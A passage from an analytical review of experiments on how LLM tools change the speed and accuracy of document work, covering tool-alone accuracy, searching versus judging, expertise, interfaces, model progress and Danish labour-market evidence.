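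This supports the explanation less than it appears to, because students rated their own skill with LLMs in the survey, and the exam was also about LLMs. Students who used LLMs well may have found the subject easier for other reasons. The higher average also conflicts with the fall in quality that Klier reported, though an exam on a well-documented subject differs from a research task at work.

### The accuracy of the tool alone

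A tool that is usually right should help people more than one that is often wrong. Several trials also scored the tool by itself, which shows how much of its advantage over unaided people was gained by those who used it.

| Trial | People alone | Tool alone | People with the tool | Share of the advantage gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court files | 88.3% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 123% |
| Planning patient care | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% | 91% |
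| Discharge notes, correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 | 72% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 71% |
| Difficult diagnoses, 50 physicians | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |

*The last column is the gain from using the tool divided by the difference between the tool alone and people alone.*

In every row, the tool scored higher than people working alone, and people scored higher with the tool than without it. The size of their gain is much harder to predict. The tool's lead in percentage points was largest on the difficult diagnoses, but physicians who used it closed almost none of that gap. An office can rule out bad tools by checking how accurate they are on their own, but it needs a trial with its own staff to find out how much a good tool helps.

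In the business case, by contrast, GPT-4's answer was usually wrong, but most consultants who had it still gave the right recommendation. Judging by the unassisted group's results, among consultants who would have been right without GPT-4, it misled at least 16% of those given only GPT-4 and at least 29% of those also given an introduction to prompting.

### Searching and judging

AI cut the time spent on court files, patients' records and the central bank's report by between a quarter and two-fifths. All three involved a lot of searching. Physicians planning patient care took longer with AI, because GPT-4 gave them more to consider and did not spare them any searching. These results suggest that AI speeds up searching more than judgement.

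The rule works better for time than for accuracy. ChatGPT made Broccia's students less accurate at finding faults in specifications. Finding faults is harder to delegate than finding a date, because the searcher does not know in advance what the answer will look like. AI also saved consultants time on the business case, but partly because some of them skipped the comparison that would have exposed the error. Time saved on a judgement task may therefore be a sign that people skipped a necessary step.

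### Expertise

Less skilled people often gain most from AI, but studies commonly exaggerate the difference by grouping people by their score on a first test and comparing how much each group improves. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants in the bottom half on a first test improved by 31% on the shoe launch with AI, while those in the top half improved by 11%. Some of that difference would appear without AI, because people who do badly on one test were partly unlucky and tend to score closer to the average on the next.

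Scores on the two tests were also only weakly related. A consultant who scored one point higher on the first test scored, on average, only 0.17 points higher on the second. The overall spread of quality did not shrink with AI either. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the introduction.

Comparing assisted and unassisted people who started at the same level avoids this problem. On the central bank's document task, staff in the top half on the first test scored 2.28 with AI and 2.05 without, a gain of 0.23 points. Those in the bottom half scored 2.12 with AI. If the halves were equal in size, the unassisted group's average implies that its bottom half scored about 1.73, which makes the gain 0.39. AI seems to have helped weaker staff more, although these subgroups averaged only 18 people each.

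*Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and proposes why their results vary. AI narrowed differences between people when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or when its output was reliably good. AI widened those differences or did harm when users had to decide which advice to accept. The first part of this explanation fits the finding by Cruces and colleagues that AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated adults on a business task.

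AI may also be limited in how much missing expertise it can replace. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked three groups at a large UK firm to do work that normally belonged to one of them. AI brought people from a related occupation closer to the specialists' performance than it brought people from a distant one. It also helped outsiders more with planning the work than with carrying it out. For document work, this suggests that a paralegal with AI may come close to a lawyer on a task where an accountant with the same tool would not, but the experiment did not test legal work.

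### The interface

The same model can help more with some kinds of task than with others. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali separated professional tasks that consisted of analysis and writing from those that required several steps in other software. One multi-step task was to extract information from several PDFs of more than 100 pages each and run statistical tests. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on the multi-step tasks, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

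Participants could exchange only text with the chatbot, so they had to move material in and out themselves. The court's tool had already read the file and placed its answers beside the questions. The smaller gain on multi-step tasks may therefore be due to the 2025 interface, and agents that can open files and operate software could make the difference much smaller.

The interface might also explain why the physicians with difficult diagnoses gained so little of GPT-4's advantage. They had to decide what to ask, whereas the dermatology trial showed participants an answer to every question. But the physicians planning patient care also had to write their own prompts, and they gained nearly all the advantage. No trial in the table compared a chatbot with a purpose-built tool using the same model and documents, so the effect of the interface is still mostly a guess.

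### How quickly the results go out of date

Most of the models in the table came out between 2022 and 2025. Researchers can measure how much a newer model changes the result by randomly assigning people to different models on the same tasks, as Merali did with 13 models and over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers.

Merali estimates that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. At that rate, a task that took 40 minutes with a 2023 model would take about 31 with a 2026 one. Time fell by about 11% a year on analysis and writing, and by about 5% on multi-step tasks, where chance could explain the trend.

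The 8% figure may be too high. Merali dated each model by the number of months between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the model's own release, and counted people without AI as month zero. Even if every model saved the same amount of time, the trend line would slope downwards because the unassisted people are at its start. Comparing only the assisted groups would show how much more time newer models save.

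The overall time saving is also unclear. AI raised base pay per minute by 81%, which would imply a 45% time saving. However, Merali reports that people without AI averaged about 25 minutes per task and all participants averaged about 26. Unless those averages cover different tasks, AI can hardly have reduced the average time. The discrepancy may come from averaging each person's pay per minute, which gives more weight to people who finish quickly.

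In Merali's study, unassisted people scored 3.5 out of 7 for quality on analysis and writing tasks. The models' own answers scored higher when more computing power had been used in training, and the best scored above 6. But people who used a model scored about 4.35 whichever one they used, so they improved the weaker models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse.

Merali concludes that people limit what they get from better models. Participants may also have used the models for only parts of the task or given them incomplete instructions, while the models working alone answered the task directly. Either way, an office cannot assume that a better model will improve its documents as much as it improves benchmark scores.

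Quality did rise with better models in Merali's earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024). A tenfold increase in training compute improved completion speed by 12.3% and grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The results may differ because translators can check each sentence against the original, while consultants have no such text to check a recommendation against. The experiments differed in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

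METR's experiments are another example of how findings can become outdated. Developers were slower with the AI tools of early 2025, but AI probably saved them time in the experiment that began that August. A newer model could also reverse the business-case result if it took account of the interview comments about the spreadsheet. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect such changes, and write that a new model may bring any given task within AI's abilities.

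The old percentages are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Findings about people's behavior are more durable, such as their tendency to accept a plausible answer that takes a lot of work to check. Even those need retesting as tools change, because people may check less when they see fewer mistakes.

### From trials to ordinary jobs

A trial measures how AI changes a chosen task, but employees do many other tasks in a week. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 Danish occupations where chatbots seemed useful. They ran the surveys in late 2023 and in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

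Humlum and Vestergaard estimated an average time saving of about 2.8% of working hours, or roughly an hour in a 40-hour week. They also compared how pay and hours changed for people with different exposure to chatbots, partly by using differences in employers' policies. They detected no effect on pay or hours in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

An updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), again found no effect two years after ChatGPT's launch, this time ruling out changes above 2%. According to a later abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the result also holds for intensive users and for workers who reported large gains.

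A 2.8% saving is compatible with much larger savings in trials. Suppose that a quarter of someone's week consists of tasks that suit AI, that they use it for half of those tasks, and that it saves 25% of the time whenever they use it. The saving over the whole week is

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 3.1%.

Finding no effect on pay is also weak evidence about productivity. If employers passed on a tenth of a 2.8% time saving, pay would rise by less than 0.3%, which is too small for either version of the study to detect. Recorded hours may not fall either, because people may fill the time they save with other work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers had added new tasks, including overseeing AI and fitting it into existing work.

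AI's effects can differ between tasks within one job. In Dillon's randomised experiment at 66 large firms, regular users of Microsoft's Copilot spent 31% less time on email and finished documents moderately faster, but their time in meetings did not change. Employees can answer email faster on their own, but they need other people's agreement to shorten a meeting. The average effect across all staff given access would be smaller than the effect on regular users, because some staff rarely open the tool.

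In document work, the discharge notes and the AI scribes at UCLA show the same gap between set tasks and ordinary practice. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that field experiments are a better guide to such effects than laboratory experiments. However, laboratory experiments make the cause of a difference clearer.

Evidence on employment is mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in US occupations more exposed to LLMs, with little or no effect on unemployment. It also describes a study of payroll records in which employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 between late 2022 and mid-2025, but rose among older workers. The fall was concentrated where AI automates tasks instead of assisting people.

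If AI is the cause, some of the time saved may appear as fewer junior hires, which a study of existing staff would miss. Pay and employment records also contain no information about accuracy.
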